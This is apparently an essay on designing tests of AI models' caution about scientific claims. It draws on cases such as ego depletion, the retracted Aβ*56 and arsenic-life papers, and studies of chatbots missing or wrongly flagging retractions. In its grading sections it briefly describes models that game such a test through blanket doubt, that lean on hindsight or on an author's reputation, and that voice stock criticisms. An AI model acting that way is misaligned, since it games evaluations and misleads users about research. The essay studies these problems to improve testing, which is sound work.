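Hormone therapy is one of the 396 medical reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues collected. They started with 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices, published in *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. They then narrowed these down in three steps:

1. They removed 1,373 trials of new practices, meaning those that doctors did not yet use outside research.
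2. They removed 1,229 trials of established practices with positive or inconclusive results. This left 415 in which an established practice did no better than an older or lesser alternative.
3. They looked for a systematic review of each practice and removed 19 cases in which the review contradicted the trial.

The 396 reversals make up 13% of all the trials but 24% of the 1,644 trials of established practices. A companion survey of cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals, which make up 4% of its 1,542 trials and 13% of the 495 that tested established practices. The percentages for established practices are a rough guide to how often such a practice fails in a trial published by a leading journal. They are a weaker guide to medicine as a whole, because researchers may prefer to test practices already in doubt.

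The list would need more work before it could serve as an answer key. Systematic reviews confirmed only 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive for 109. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found no review for the other 78. Some of the trials also did not rule out a real benefit. One tested yearly mammograms from about age 40 in 160,921 women and found 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer. The survey counts this as a reversal because the result was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from 34% fewer deaths to 4% more. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force returned to recommending screening from age 40.

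The survey's dates also need checking. Because it starts in 2003, it lists hormone therapy under a 2013 overview of the WHI trials, eleven years after the result that changed most doctors' minds.

### Ego depletion

Random assignment removes the problem of healthier people choosing the treatment, but a large set of randomised experiments can still mislead. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced the term "ego depletion" for the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In a typical experiment, half the participants begin with a task that requires self-control, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, while the other half do an easier version. Everyone then does a second task that also requires self-control.

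In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 such comparisons from 83 studies. People who had done the harder first task did worse on the second by 0.62 standard deviations, as Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*. With a gap of that size, about 73% of the "depleted" participants would score below the other group's average.

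Choices made during analysis could help explain how so many studies could be wrong. If the effect did not exist, only about 1 study in 40 would find a significant result in the predicted direction by chance, so 83 successes would require more than 3,300 studies. But researchers can often choose among several outcome measures, or decide which participants to exclude after seeing the data. If such choices raised the success rate to 1 in 4, about 330 studies would be enough. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* describes later analyses that raised suspicions of both selective publication and this kind of search for significance.

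One way to check is to see whether the effect shrinks as studies grow. The following numbers are invented:

| People in the study | Standard error | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The average effect is 0.62, but each effect is about three times its standard error, the typical size of its chance error. If the three effects are plotted against their standard errors, a line through them reaches zero where the standard error is zero, as it would be in an infinitely large study. PET, a bias-correction method, fits a line of this kind.

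Evan Carter and Michael McCullough applied PET to the 2010 data and published the result in 2014. *Cognitive Reserve?* reports that the effect disappeared and even turned slightly negative, and that nobody had reported a test for publication bias until Carter and McCullough received the data on individual studies. PET can overcorrect when an effect is real, so this was a strong warning rather than a refutation. Another meta-analysis, which included unpublished studies and set stricter criteria, found a reliable effect only when the second task was a standardised test, according to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*.

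Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis, who had both worked on the favourable meta-analysis, then led a test at 23 laboratories with 2,141 people. It did not replicate the effect. A sample of that size has about a 95% chance of detecting an effect a quarter as large as 0.62, assuming the effect is the same in every laboratory. *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences* (Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues, 2016) used a different first task and a preregistered plan, and also found no effect.

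Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the 23 laboratories had used a weakened task. In the original version, participants first got used to crossing out every letter "e" and then had to resist the habit under new rules. The laboratories had left out the first stage. This objection is reasonable for that task, but it does not explain why other tasks failed as well. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues (2021) ran another preregistered test at 36 laboratories and found an effect of about 0.06. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that this test does not settle the question either way.

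In 2026 some researchers still defend a smaller effect, or one that needs better tasks to bring it out. But blaming the tasks makes it harder to explain why similar tasks had worked so reliably in small studies. A reader in 2010 could have asked whether the larger studies found smaller effects, even without knowing that the later large tests would fail. A fair answer then would have been that some effect was likely but 0.62 was probably too high.

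### The amyloid protein Aβ*56

Wider reading would have helped with hormones and ego depletion, but far less with a claim that rested on altered images. In *A specific amyloid-beta protein assembly in the brain impairs memory* (2006), Lesné and colleagues studied mice with a human gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. These mice develop memory problems in middle age without losing nerve cells. The paper attributed the problems to a specific cluster of the protein amyloid-beta, named Aβ*56. *Researchers plan to retract landmark Alzheimer's paper containing doctored images* reports that rats injected with Aβ*56 also developed memory problems, and that funding for related work then rose sharply.

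Much of the evidence consisted of images called Western blots, in which each protein appears as a dark band at a position that depends on its size. In July 2022 the journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* on signs that someone had altered the images. *Nature* retracted the paper two years later. Its *Retraction Note* (2024) lists "splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool" and adds that the data could not be verified from the surviving records. The senior author, Karen Ashe, and five co-authors agreed with the retraction, while Sylvain Lesné disagreed.

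Someone reading only the text in 2006 would have found little to object to. Lesné and Ashe declared a patent application on Aβ*56, but many honest researchers file patents. The finding was new, came from animals and had not been independently replicated, which justified ordinary caution about whether it would matter for patients. None of this pointed to manipulated images. The text describes what the images supposedly show, so it reads the same whether or not they are genuine.

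A reader who could examine the images had a better chance. Reed, Hofmeister and colleagues' *Retraction notice* records that, in a separate case, a journal retracted a paper by some of the same researchers because one of its figures appeared to duplicate a figure from 2006. Both figures were in print, so anyone with the right software could have compared them. A tester who gives a model only the text should not expect it to detect this kind of duplication.

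The retraction removed the paper's evidence without showing that Aβ*56 does not exist. *Aβ*56 is a stable oligomer that impairs memory function in mice* (Liu, Lapcinski and colleagues, 2024) reports finding the cluster again and confirming its effect on memory. Ashe also told Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, that her staff regularly detect it in some of their mice. But the 2024 paper comes from Ashe's own laboratory, so it is not the independent confirmation that the claim needs. As of 2026, "Aβ*56 impairs memory" is unconfirmed, and marking it false in an answer key would go beyond the evidence.

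The claim is also much narrower than the amyloid hypothesis, the theory that a build-up of amyloid-beta triggers Alzheimer's disease. That theory draws on decades of other work, including the genetic link that led researchers to breed such mice. BioCentury's *Suspect papers on β-amyloid have little bearing on Alzheimer’s therapies* (2022) reported that none of the amyloid treatments then in development depended on Aβ*56. A careful assistant would stop relying on the 2006 paper and change its view of the wider theory only slightly.

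### Arsenic-based life

The paper on arsenic-based life itself contained the most important warnings. *A bacterium that can grow by using arsenic instead of phosphorus* (Wolfe-Simon, Blum and colleagues, 2010) described GFAJ-1, a microbe from Mono Lake in California. Cells normally get their phosphorus from phosphate. Arsenate is a chemically similar compound that contains arsenic instead. The microbe multiplied more than 20-fold in six days when given arsenate and no added phosphate, but reportedly did not grow when given neither. Wolfe-Simon and colleagues also detected arsenic in samples of its DNA, and X-ray measurements suggested that the arsenic occupied phosphorus's usual place.

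Wolfe-Simon and colleagues acknowledged in the paper that the growth medium contained 3.1 micromoles of phosphate per litre as an impurity, and that chemists expected the bonds arsenic would form in DNA to be far less stable in water than the normal ones. They argued that the impurity was too small to support growth and that parts of the cell might keep water away from the bonds.

The journal's three reviewers were enthusiastic. Sandwalk's *Reviewing the "Arseniclife" Paper* (2013) reprints excerpts that *USA Today* had obtained under freedom of information law, and one reviewer praised the "appropriate caution in interpreting results". Two days after publication, the microbiologist Rosie Redfield reached the opposite conclusion in RRResearch's *Arsenic-associated bacteria (NASA's claims)* (2010). She calculated how many cells the phosphate impurity could support:

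- The medium contained about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ phosphorus atoms per millilitre.
- Each cell would need about 2 × 10⁷ of them.
- The impurity could therefore support about 9.5 × 10⁷ cells per millilitre.

The paper reported only 2 to 3 × 10⁷ cells per millilitre, so the bacteria could have grown without using any arsenic. Redfield also noticed that the DNA from arsenate-grown cells had only twice as much arsenic, relative to carbon, as the DNA from phosphate-grown cells. Apparently nobody had properly washed the DNA or separated it from the gel, so the arsenic might have been left over from the growth medium.

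The criticism had weak points too. Redfield's first calculation had a misplaced decimal point, which she corrected. In December 2010, Zimmer published the reactions of a dozen or more scientists in *Of arsenic and aliens*. One of them, Hazel Barton, thought Redfield's review was flawed, but she and most of the others also rejected the paper's case. The only wholly positive reply came from Gayle Woloschak, an expert in the X-ray method, who praised how the team had used it. Her praise did not address the critics' main complaint that the samples were probably contaminated.

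Chemists had a simpler objection. Benner (2013), in *Models and Standards of Proof in Cross-Disciplinary Science*, explains that when a compound survives in water, chemists infer that it does not contain these arsenic bonds. By that reasoning, the long, intact DNA in the paper's own gel image was evidence against the claim.

In 2012, *Absence of detectable arsenate in DNA from arsenate-grown GFAJ-1 cells* (Reaves, Sinha and colleagues) tested the claim directly, using the microbe obtained from the original team. The first DNA samples contained about as much arsenic as the 2010 paper had reported, but rinsing with water removed most of it. Tests after further purification ruled out arsenic above about 0.1% of the phosphorus level, compared with the original estimate of 4%. The DNA was still intact after two months in storage. Swiss researchers reached the same conclusion in a second paper,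 according to Science News' *Arsenic-based life gets even more toxic*.

The original team's complaint that these experiments differed from theirs has some basis. When Reaves and colleagues tried the published medium, the microbe did not grow until they added a nutrient, and they were not sure why their results differed. This leaves some doubt about what made the microbe depend on arsenate in 2010. The difference does much less to support the claim about DNA, because the arsenic washed off.

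*Science* retracted the paper in July 2025, more than fourteen years after Redfield's critique, and the timing had little to do with new evidence. According to Retraction Watch, the process began after a *New York Times* reporter contacted the journal about the lead author, Felisa Wolfe-Simon. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that NASA, which had helped fund the research, did not support the retraction. The editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, said the journal had no plans to review its other papers with published technical criticisms, so some equally weak papers may remain unretracted.

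### Where the warnings were

The four claims can be sorted by where a reader could have found the main warning:

| Claim | Location of the warning | What it was | Available from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenic replaces phosphorus in a microbe | In the paper | Phosphate in the medium, unstable bonds | December 2010 |
| Hormone therapy prevents heart disease | In the wider literature | Healthier users, the HERS trial | 1998 |
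| Self-control runs out with use | In the wider literature | Signs of publication bias | 2014, or earlier with the individual results |
| Aβ*56 impairs memory | Nowhere in the public text | Altered images | 2022 |

Which row a case belongs in depends on what the reader knows and can examine. An epidemiologist could have recognised the weakness of the hormone studies from their design alone, and Aβ*56 might have belonged in the first row for a reader with image-checking software. The 5-HTTLPR claim belongs in two rows because its paper reported borderline results and the wider literature showed how rarely such findings replicated.

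A tester can use this classification to decide what to give a model. The arsenic paper is enough on its own. For hormone therapy, the model also needs HERS, and for ego depletion it needs the results and sample sizes of individual studies. The text of the Aβ*56 paper cannot show that a model lacks caution, but it can help show whether the model is using hindsight. If a model asked to judge as of 2006 rates this paper as much more suspicious than similar mouse studies, and cannot justify the difference from the text, its judgment probably reflects knowledge of the retraction.

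## Grading caution without rewarding blanket doubt

Claims about 5-HTTLPR, ego depletion and arsenic-based life all lost the standing they once had. If a tester uses only claims like these, a model that doubts every claim will get the best score. Giving every claim a 10% chance of holding up produces a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.01 when all the claims were reversed. When half the claims are sound, the same strategy scores 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

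### The mix of claims

If a share f of the claims held up, a model that always answers p gets a Brier score of

f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p²

| Share that held up | Always 10% | Always 50% | Always the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

A few control claims are therefore not enough. Until they make up 30% of the test, a model that doubts everything scores better than one that always answers 50%. The last column shows f(1 − f), the score of the best constant answer. A tester should require models to beat that score, because a model may guess the mix of claims from the kind of test it is taking.

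A test split evenly between claims that held up and claims that didn't penalizes blanket doubt, but it may not resemble the real literature. Suppose only 20% of new claims in a field hold up, and a model sensibly gives a typical one a 20% chance. On an evenly split test, this model will look much too doubtful, because raising the base rate from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds by four and makes 50% the right answer for a typical claim. This could partly explain the underconfidence that Igoe and colleagues found on their evenly split hypotheses, if the models expected fewer of them to be true.

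Telling the model in advance what share of the claims were later reversed solves this. The tester can also present claims in pairs, one reversed and one sound, and ask which is more likely to hold up. A model that gives both claims a 10% chance of holding up can only guess, so it will get about half the pairs right.

### A detector tested on failures

The same problem affects tools that flag papers instead of giving probabilities. Replication Radar, built by Rhea Karty, a pre-doctoral fellow at Harvard, looks for signs that a research field is fragile, such as tight clusters of authors, rings of papers that cite one another, and small samples. Its funder reports in Cosmos Institute's *Radical ethical disagreement, latent reasoning, replication crises, and more* that it detected most of the papers involved in psychology's replication crisis, using only data from before the crisis. (A different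 tool with the same name, described in Replication Radar's *methodology & data provenance* (2026), looks up whether anyone has already replicated a paper.)

Cosmos Institute does not report how many sound papers Karty's tool flagged, and the result means little without that number. Suppose 400 of 1,000 papers will fail to replicate, and the tool flags 320 of those 400. If it also flags 120 of the 600 sound papers, 73% of its flags are right. If it flags 480 of the sound papers, only 40% are right, which is no better than picking papers at random.

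Using only old data does not remove all hindsight either. Karty chose the warning signs after the crisis, when psychologists already knew much about what the failed papers had in common. She also designed the tool to assess fields rather than single papers, so it may well flag sound work in a fragile field. The philosopher Carole Lee (2026) warns that scientists tend to reuse markers of credibility for purposes they don't suit, and that AI tools for evaluating science are particularly prone to this. Treating a sign of a fragile field as a verdict on one paper would be an example. A fairer check would be to run the tool, with the same settings and cut-off date, on psychology papers whose findings did replicate.

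### Choosing control claims

Control claims are useful only if a model cannot tell them from the reversed claims by some superficial feature. A tester should match them on at least five:

- **Field.** If the reversals come from psychology and the controls from chemistry, a model can score well by distrusting psychology.
- **Date.** Older claims have had more time to fall, so a model could simply doubt whatever is old.
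- **Design.** A set of failed observational studies and successful randomised trials tests only whether the model prefers trials.
- **Sample size.** Otherwise "small means false" may be all a model needs to know.
- **Prominence.** Models have read more about famous claims, including how they ended.

The link between the gene APOE and cognitive ageing is a reasonable control for 5-HTTLPR, because it also came from candidate-gene research but did replicate.

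Matching on design and sample size has a drawback, because both are good reasons for doubt. Small studies do fail more often, and a model that takes this into account deserves credit, but it gets none in a perfectly matched set. One solution is to use both a matched set, which shows whether the model can judge papers by more than the obvious signs, and a random sample of the literature, which shows how well it would do in ordinary use. On the random sample, the tester can also fit a simple formula that uses only year, sample size and number of citations. If the model can't beat the formula, the test hasn't shown that it gains anything from reading the papers.

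A control claim also needs evidence that it held up. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, an entry in the open-science group FORRT's online replication atlas, cautions that a missing record does not mean a finding failed. It does not mean the finding succeeded either, since perhaps nobody has tried to replicate it. Suppose 100 control claims are labeled sound, but 10 of them are untested and actually false. A model that correctly gives those ten a 10% chance of being true will have a squared error of 0.81 on each, while a model that gives them 90% will have an error of only 0.01. The tester should therefore require the same strength of evidence for both labels, so if calling a claim reversed takes a large independent study, calling one sound should too.

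### Claims that experts doubted and later accepted

Some controls should be claims that looked weak to most experts at first but later held up. If the test contains few of these, a model can do well by siding with whatever most experts believed.

The best-known example is the claim that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes stomach ulcers. Doctors had blamed stress and diet, and later stomach acid, according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Acid-reducing drugs became the standard treatment, although ulcers often came back. In 1982 two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, linked ulcers to the bacterium. *Delayed Gratification*, an account of the long delay that followed, reports that doctors had thought the stomach was sterile and that the Australian Gastroenterological Society rejected Marshall's study that year. *The Lancet* published it in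 1984. That July, Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria to test his idea, according to the Lasker Foundation's *Gut feeling*.

A careful reader in 1984 could still have had doubts. Every infected person in the study had gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but the bacterium might have been settling in stomachs that were already inflamed. An experiment on one man could not show what causes ulcers in the population. However, the frequent relapses were a weakness of the acid theory. A reasonable response would have been to give a probability of about 35% and propose a trial comparing how often ulcers returned in patients who did and did not receive antibiotics.

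Ten years later the evidence was much stronger. *Helicobacter pylori in peptic ulcer disease* (1994), a consensus statement from a conference at the US National Institutes of Health, concluded that infected ulcer patients need antimicrobial drugs. The panel left open whether treating the infection helps people with indigestion but no ulcer, and called for more research on a link with stomach cancer. A tester using an as-of date of 1994 could ask about all three claims and expect a different level of confidence in each. A model with blanket doubt about medical claims would give all three the same low probability.

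*H. pylori* is a risky choice for a test because it is famous. A model may have memorized that Marshall drank the bacterium and that he and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005. Using too many stories of this kind would also reward a model for accepting any claim that experts reject, even though experts are sometimes right, as they were when they immediately doubted the claim of arsenic-based life.

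### Why famous failures mislead

A tester who lists reversals from memory will mostly list scandals and surprises, because the reversals people remember usually involve a striking claim and a dramatic collapse. Ego depletion is one example, whereas most of the 396 medical reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues collected are known only to specialists. A model could do well on the famous cases by learning to assign low confidence to bold, widely publicised findings, yet still assign too much confidence to a dull trial of a routine treatment, which is closer to what a research assistant usually has to assess.

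Famous cases also come with years of commentary on what the original researchers should have noticed. The commentary makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were and gives a model ready-made criticisms to repeat.

It is better to choose the claims before looking up how they turned out. A tester could draw 200 claims at random from a list like the 3,017 trials that Herrera-Perez and colleagues started with, settle their wording, and only then look for later evidence. The tester would have to leave out some claims because they had no clear outcome. The rest would include both reversed and sound claims, in roughly their natural proportions.

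### What knowing the outcome does to people

Someone still has to decide what a good answer would have been at the as-of date, and that person usually knows how the claim turned out.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome affects judgments of how likely it was. He gave students in Israel short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, each with four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence saying that a particular outcome had happened, which was false for three of the groups. All the students then used the description to estimate how likely each outcome had been.

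| Outcome of the war | Estimate by students told nothing | Estimate by students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across all the events. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

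In a second experiment, he told students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and the average effect was still 9.2 points. In a third, he asked students to guess how others who did not know the outcome had answered, and the average effect was 8.7 points. Anyone who now writes a model answer for 5-HTTLPR as of 2003 faces the same task as the students in the third experiment.

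The outcome students were told also affected which facts they thought mattered. Students told that the British won rated the relevance of British officers having learned caution only after defeats at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for those told that the Gurkhas won and 4.3 for those told nothing. This may be a bigger problem for answer keys than the shift in probabilities. Someone who knows that the depression claim failed will readily list its borderline p-values but can easily forget the mouse and monkey experiments that made it plausible.

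FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's experiments and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tried the same with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure may not be independent of this one, since both studies examined depressive symptoms and report their results in almost the same words. The bias itself has much wider support. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight bias*, count more than 800 papers on it, including work on medical diagnosis and labour disputes. But its size varies, so a tester cannot correct an answer key by adding back nine points.

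Some of this research used scientific findings, which are closer to the claims in a test of AI caution. In a 1977 study by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff, people who read an experiment's result thought it more likely to replicate than did people who had to imagine that result. Asking them to explain how the opposite could have happened reduced the bias but didn't remove it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that Chen and colleagues successfully replicated one of these experiments with 608 people.

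Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, found little sign of the bias in two similar experiments. They suspect they removed it by accident, because they asked every participant to explain an alternative result before giving a rating. No group skipped this step, so they could not check. Asking anyone who writes an answer key to first explain how the claim might have turned out the other way would still be an easy precaution.

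### Blaming a good decision for a bad result

A grader can correctly estimate how likely a claim was to hold up and still mark an answer down because the claim failed. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988) separated it from hindsight bias in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by telling people the probabilities involved. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed.

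Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said no, but outcomes had affected their ratings. Another experiment used bets decided by a fair roulette wheel, so nothing about the person who made the bet could be inferred from a loss. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to turn down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300 at an average of 7.5 when the bet won and −6.5 when it lost.

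Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Those who saw a success rated the physician's decision 1.81, and those who saw a failure rated it 0.45, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. Unlike the students in 1988, most participants thought that outcomes should count, so part of the gap may reflect their considered opinion. Among the 44 who thought outcomes should not count, the gap was smaller but still substantial, at 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08).

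Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad decision if the person judging it does not know what the decision-maker knew. Similarly, when a model gives only a probability, its record over many claims is the best evidence of its judgement. Whether a single claim held up adds very little if the model has set out its evidence and reasons in full.

### Three standards for a good answer

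A tester could grade answers against the eventual outcome, against what experts said at the time, or against a rubric that lists what a well-reasoned answer should contain. Here is how three invented answers about *H. pylori* and ulcers, all dated 1984, would do under each standard:

| Answer | Squared error against the outcome | Agreement with experts of the time | Quality of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
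| 5%, because bacteria cannot live in the stomach | 0.90 | High | Poor |
| 35%, because the link with gastritis is strong but nobody has shown that the bacteria cause ulcers | 0.42 | Moderate | Good |
| 95%, because experts always resist new ideas | 0.0025 | Low | Poor |

Only the rubric favours the second answer. The outcome favours the third, whose reasoning would support any rejected theory.

Grading against outcomes becomes more reliable as the number of claims grows. Suppose 70% of claims of a certain kind hold up. A careful model gives each one a 70% chance of holding up, while an overconfident model gives each one 95%. On a single claim, the overconfident model scores better 70% of the time. Over ten independent claims, the careful model has about an 85% chance of scoring better, and over forty, about 94%. Smaller differences take far more claims to detect. For example, it takes more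 than 200 claims to distinguish the careful model from one that always answers 80% with a similar level of reliability. A test with a dozen famous reversals is much too small for this, and disputes about which claims have been overturned make the scores even less certain.

Expert opinion from the time is free of hindsight, but it can be wrong, as it was about ulcers in 1982 and about hormones and heart disease in the 1990s. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that as scientists come to share methods, data and collaborators, they grow more certain while their findings become less likely to replicate. If that is right, a strong consensus in a close-knit field is a poor standard for grading caution. Experts may also disagree, as the journal's reviewers and Rosie Redfield did about the arsenic paper.

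A model can also learn to imitate expert judgement without learning to identify which claims are reliable. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes three AI systems built to predict how experts would rate the replicability of scientific claims. Their predictions matched the overall pattern of expert ratings modestly well. However, on the limited set of claims with known replication results, the predictions did not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not.

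A rubric can give credit for a well-reasoned answer to a claim that later fell. The fair answer on ego depletion in 2010, that some effect was likely but probably smaller than published, does not become careless because later tests failed. A rubric for such cases might ask whether the answer:

- states a probability and a precise version of the claim
- gives the best evidence on both sides, all from before the as-of date
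- names a weakness specific to this study
- describes a result that would change the probability, and by roughly how much

Someone who knows that a claim failed will probably write a rubric with more reasons for doubt than for belief. Writing a single rubric for both reversed and control claims, before choosing the claims, limits this bias. Models can also earn points with stock criticisms such as "the sample was small and the result needs replication", which apply to most new findings. One way to detect this is to remove the names and numbers from an answer and ask a grader which of five claims it is about. If the grader cannot tell, the reasons were too general to deserve credit.

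A model might also give excellent reasons and then a probability that does not follow from them, so it makes sense to score the probabilities against outcomes over a large set of claims and grade the reasons separately. Expert opinion from the time is best used to show whether the model did better or worse than people with the same evidence.

### Keeping the outcome from graders

Graders can assess reasons without knowing what happened to the claim, and Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that hiding the outcome from them works better than telling them to ignore it. Hiding it is difficult for well-known reversals, because anyone expert enough to grade an answer about 5-HTTLPR probably knows its history. Researchers from a neighbouring field are less likely to know it, but they may also miss a subtle point. Using obscure claims helps, and so does mixing in controls, since a grader who sees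 only reversals will soon guess that every claim failed. After grading, the tester can ask each grader how they think the claim turned out and analyse the scores from those who recognised it separately.

AI graders have similar difficulties. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked two models to make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Telling the models to ignore these details moved their answers further, on average, from the ones they gave when the details were missing. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the average distance grew from 3.85 to 4.64 on a log-odds scale. Letting a model consult a fresh copy of itself that had never seen the details worked much better.

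The experiment did not involve research outcomes, but it suggests that a tester should leave the outcome out of an AI grader's instructions instead of asking the grader to disregard it. Leaving it out doesn't help if the grader learned the outcome in training, because a fresh copy would know it too.

A tester can also measure how much outcomes sway a group of graders, human or AI, using a method close to Fischhoff's. The tester collects answers about obscure claims, tells half the graders that each claim held up and the other half that it failed, and compares the marks. If the same answer gets 8 out of 10 from one half and 5 from the other, the three-point gap comes from the reported outcome, because everything else was the same. The tester should tell human graders the truth afterwards.

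## Whether models know which findings were retracted or overturned

A model's knowledge of retractions is much easier to grade than its judgement, because a journal either has retracted a paper or hasn't. Several research teams have therefore asked models directly about retractions. Their results depend heavily on whether the model could search, how they worded the question, and which sound papers they included alongside the retracted ones.

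### Models working from memory

Thelwall tested three offline models, which cannot search the internet, on 161 retracted papers that they had a good chance of recognizing as retracted. The papers had all attracted heavy attention in the news, on social media or on Wikipedia, and journals had retracted them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. Thelwall gave the models each paper's title and abstract and asked whether the journal had retracted it, why, and what the notice said. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B missed 82% of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 27B missed 84%, and DeepSeek R1 70B missed 88%.

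Asking all three models would have helped only a little. Together they recognised 36 of the 161 papers, and all three recognised the same 14. Independent guesses at the same rates would have produced fewer than one paper in common, on average, so the models had apparently learned about the same few retractions from overlapping training data. Even when their answers were correct, they often gave wrong explanations. For example, Gemma attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, whereas the journal's notice described misreported materials, measurements and data processing.

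These figures may somewhat understate what the models knew. The prompt told them to answer from the title and abstract, which they could do without using anything they had learned in training. They often justified a "no" by saying that the text contained no sign of a retraction.

To measure false alarms, Thelwall asked the models the same question about 34,070 papers from eight journals of the publisher MDPI. Given titles and abstracts, the models wrongly described a paper as retracted in 28 of almost 49,000 usable answers, or about one in 1,700. Given full texts, they made this mistake 55 times, although about half of the full-text answers were missing or in the wrong format.

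In ordinary use, even this low rate could produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose journals have retracted 200 of 100,000 papers. A model that recognises 15% of retractions, the average for the three models, will find 30 of them. If it also flags one in 1,700 of the sound papers, it will add about 59 false alarms, so only about a third of its flags will be right. In this example, a flag still raises the chance of a retraction from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 3, so it is worth checking the journal's website, although Thelwall considers it safe to ignore a model's claim that a paper has been retracted.

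The MDPI papers were also easy controls, because most had never been famous or disputed. Fletcher and Stevenson (2025), in *Predicting retracted research*, used a better comparison. They paired each retracted paper with a sound one from the same journal and year, and removed papers whose text revealed whether they had been retracted. GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified every paper in the test set as not retracted, so they were right exactly half the time. After Fletcher and Stevenson trained two smaller models for the task, those models flagged more than 95% of the retracted papers but also about 90% of the sound ones.

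Models trained on so much scientific writing still miss famous retractions, probably in part because other scientists rarely mention them. Fletcher and Stevenson cite a study of 7,813 retracted papers, which found that only 5.4% of the passages citing these papers acknowledged the retraction. A model's training data will therefore mostly present the papers as valid.

### Suspicion by name

False alarms were far more common when a list of papers included many by one discredited author. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 experiment in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers and asked which had been retracted. The list contained three groups:

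- the 50 most cited retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than almost anyone else
- his 50 most cited papers that journals had not retracted
- 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt

On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other authors named Boldt.

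The gap suggests the chatbots were partly judging by reputation. They cannot have relied on Boldt's name alone, since they flagged his retracted papers more often than his sound ones. Subject matter could also explain part of the gap, because his sound papers probably resemble his retracted ones more than his namesakes' work does. The request also implied that some of the papers had been retracted, which may be why even the namesakes' papers drew far more false alarms than Thelwall's controls.

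An author's record is a legitimate reason to read a paper more carefully, but a poor basis for stating that a journal has retracted it. In a backtest, a model that doubts one of Boldt's early papers because of his name is using hindsight, because his reputation comes from retractions that happened after he published the papers. A tester can detect this by including sound papers by the same author among the controls, or by removing the authors' names.

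Metze's team questioned seven of the chatbots again three months later. This time some replies described a paper as "worth double-checking" or likely to have been retracted. Metze considers such answers useless in practice. He has a point when the question is about a public record, since a model that can't check the record should say so plainly.

### When nobody mentions retraction

Most users ask an AI assistant for a summary of a paper or whether something is true, not whether the paper has been retracted. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) reports a test closer to this situation, run in September 2024 on GPT-4o mini without web access. The researchers gave the model the titles and abstracts of 217 prominent papers, most of them retracted and the rest corrected or publicly questioned. They had it rate each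 paper's quality 30 times on the four-star scale of Britain's national research assessment.

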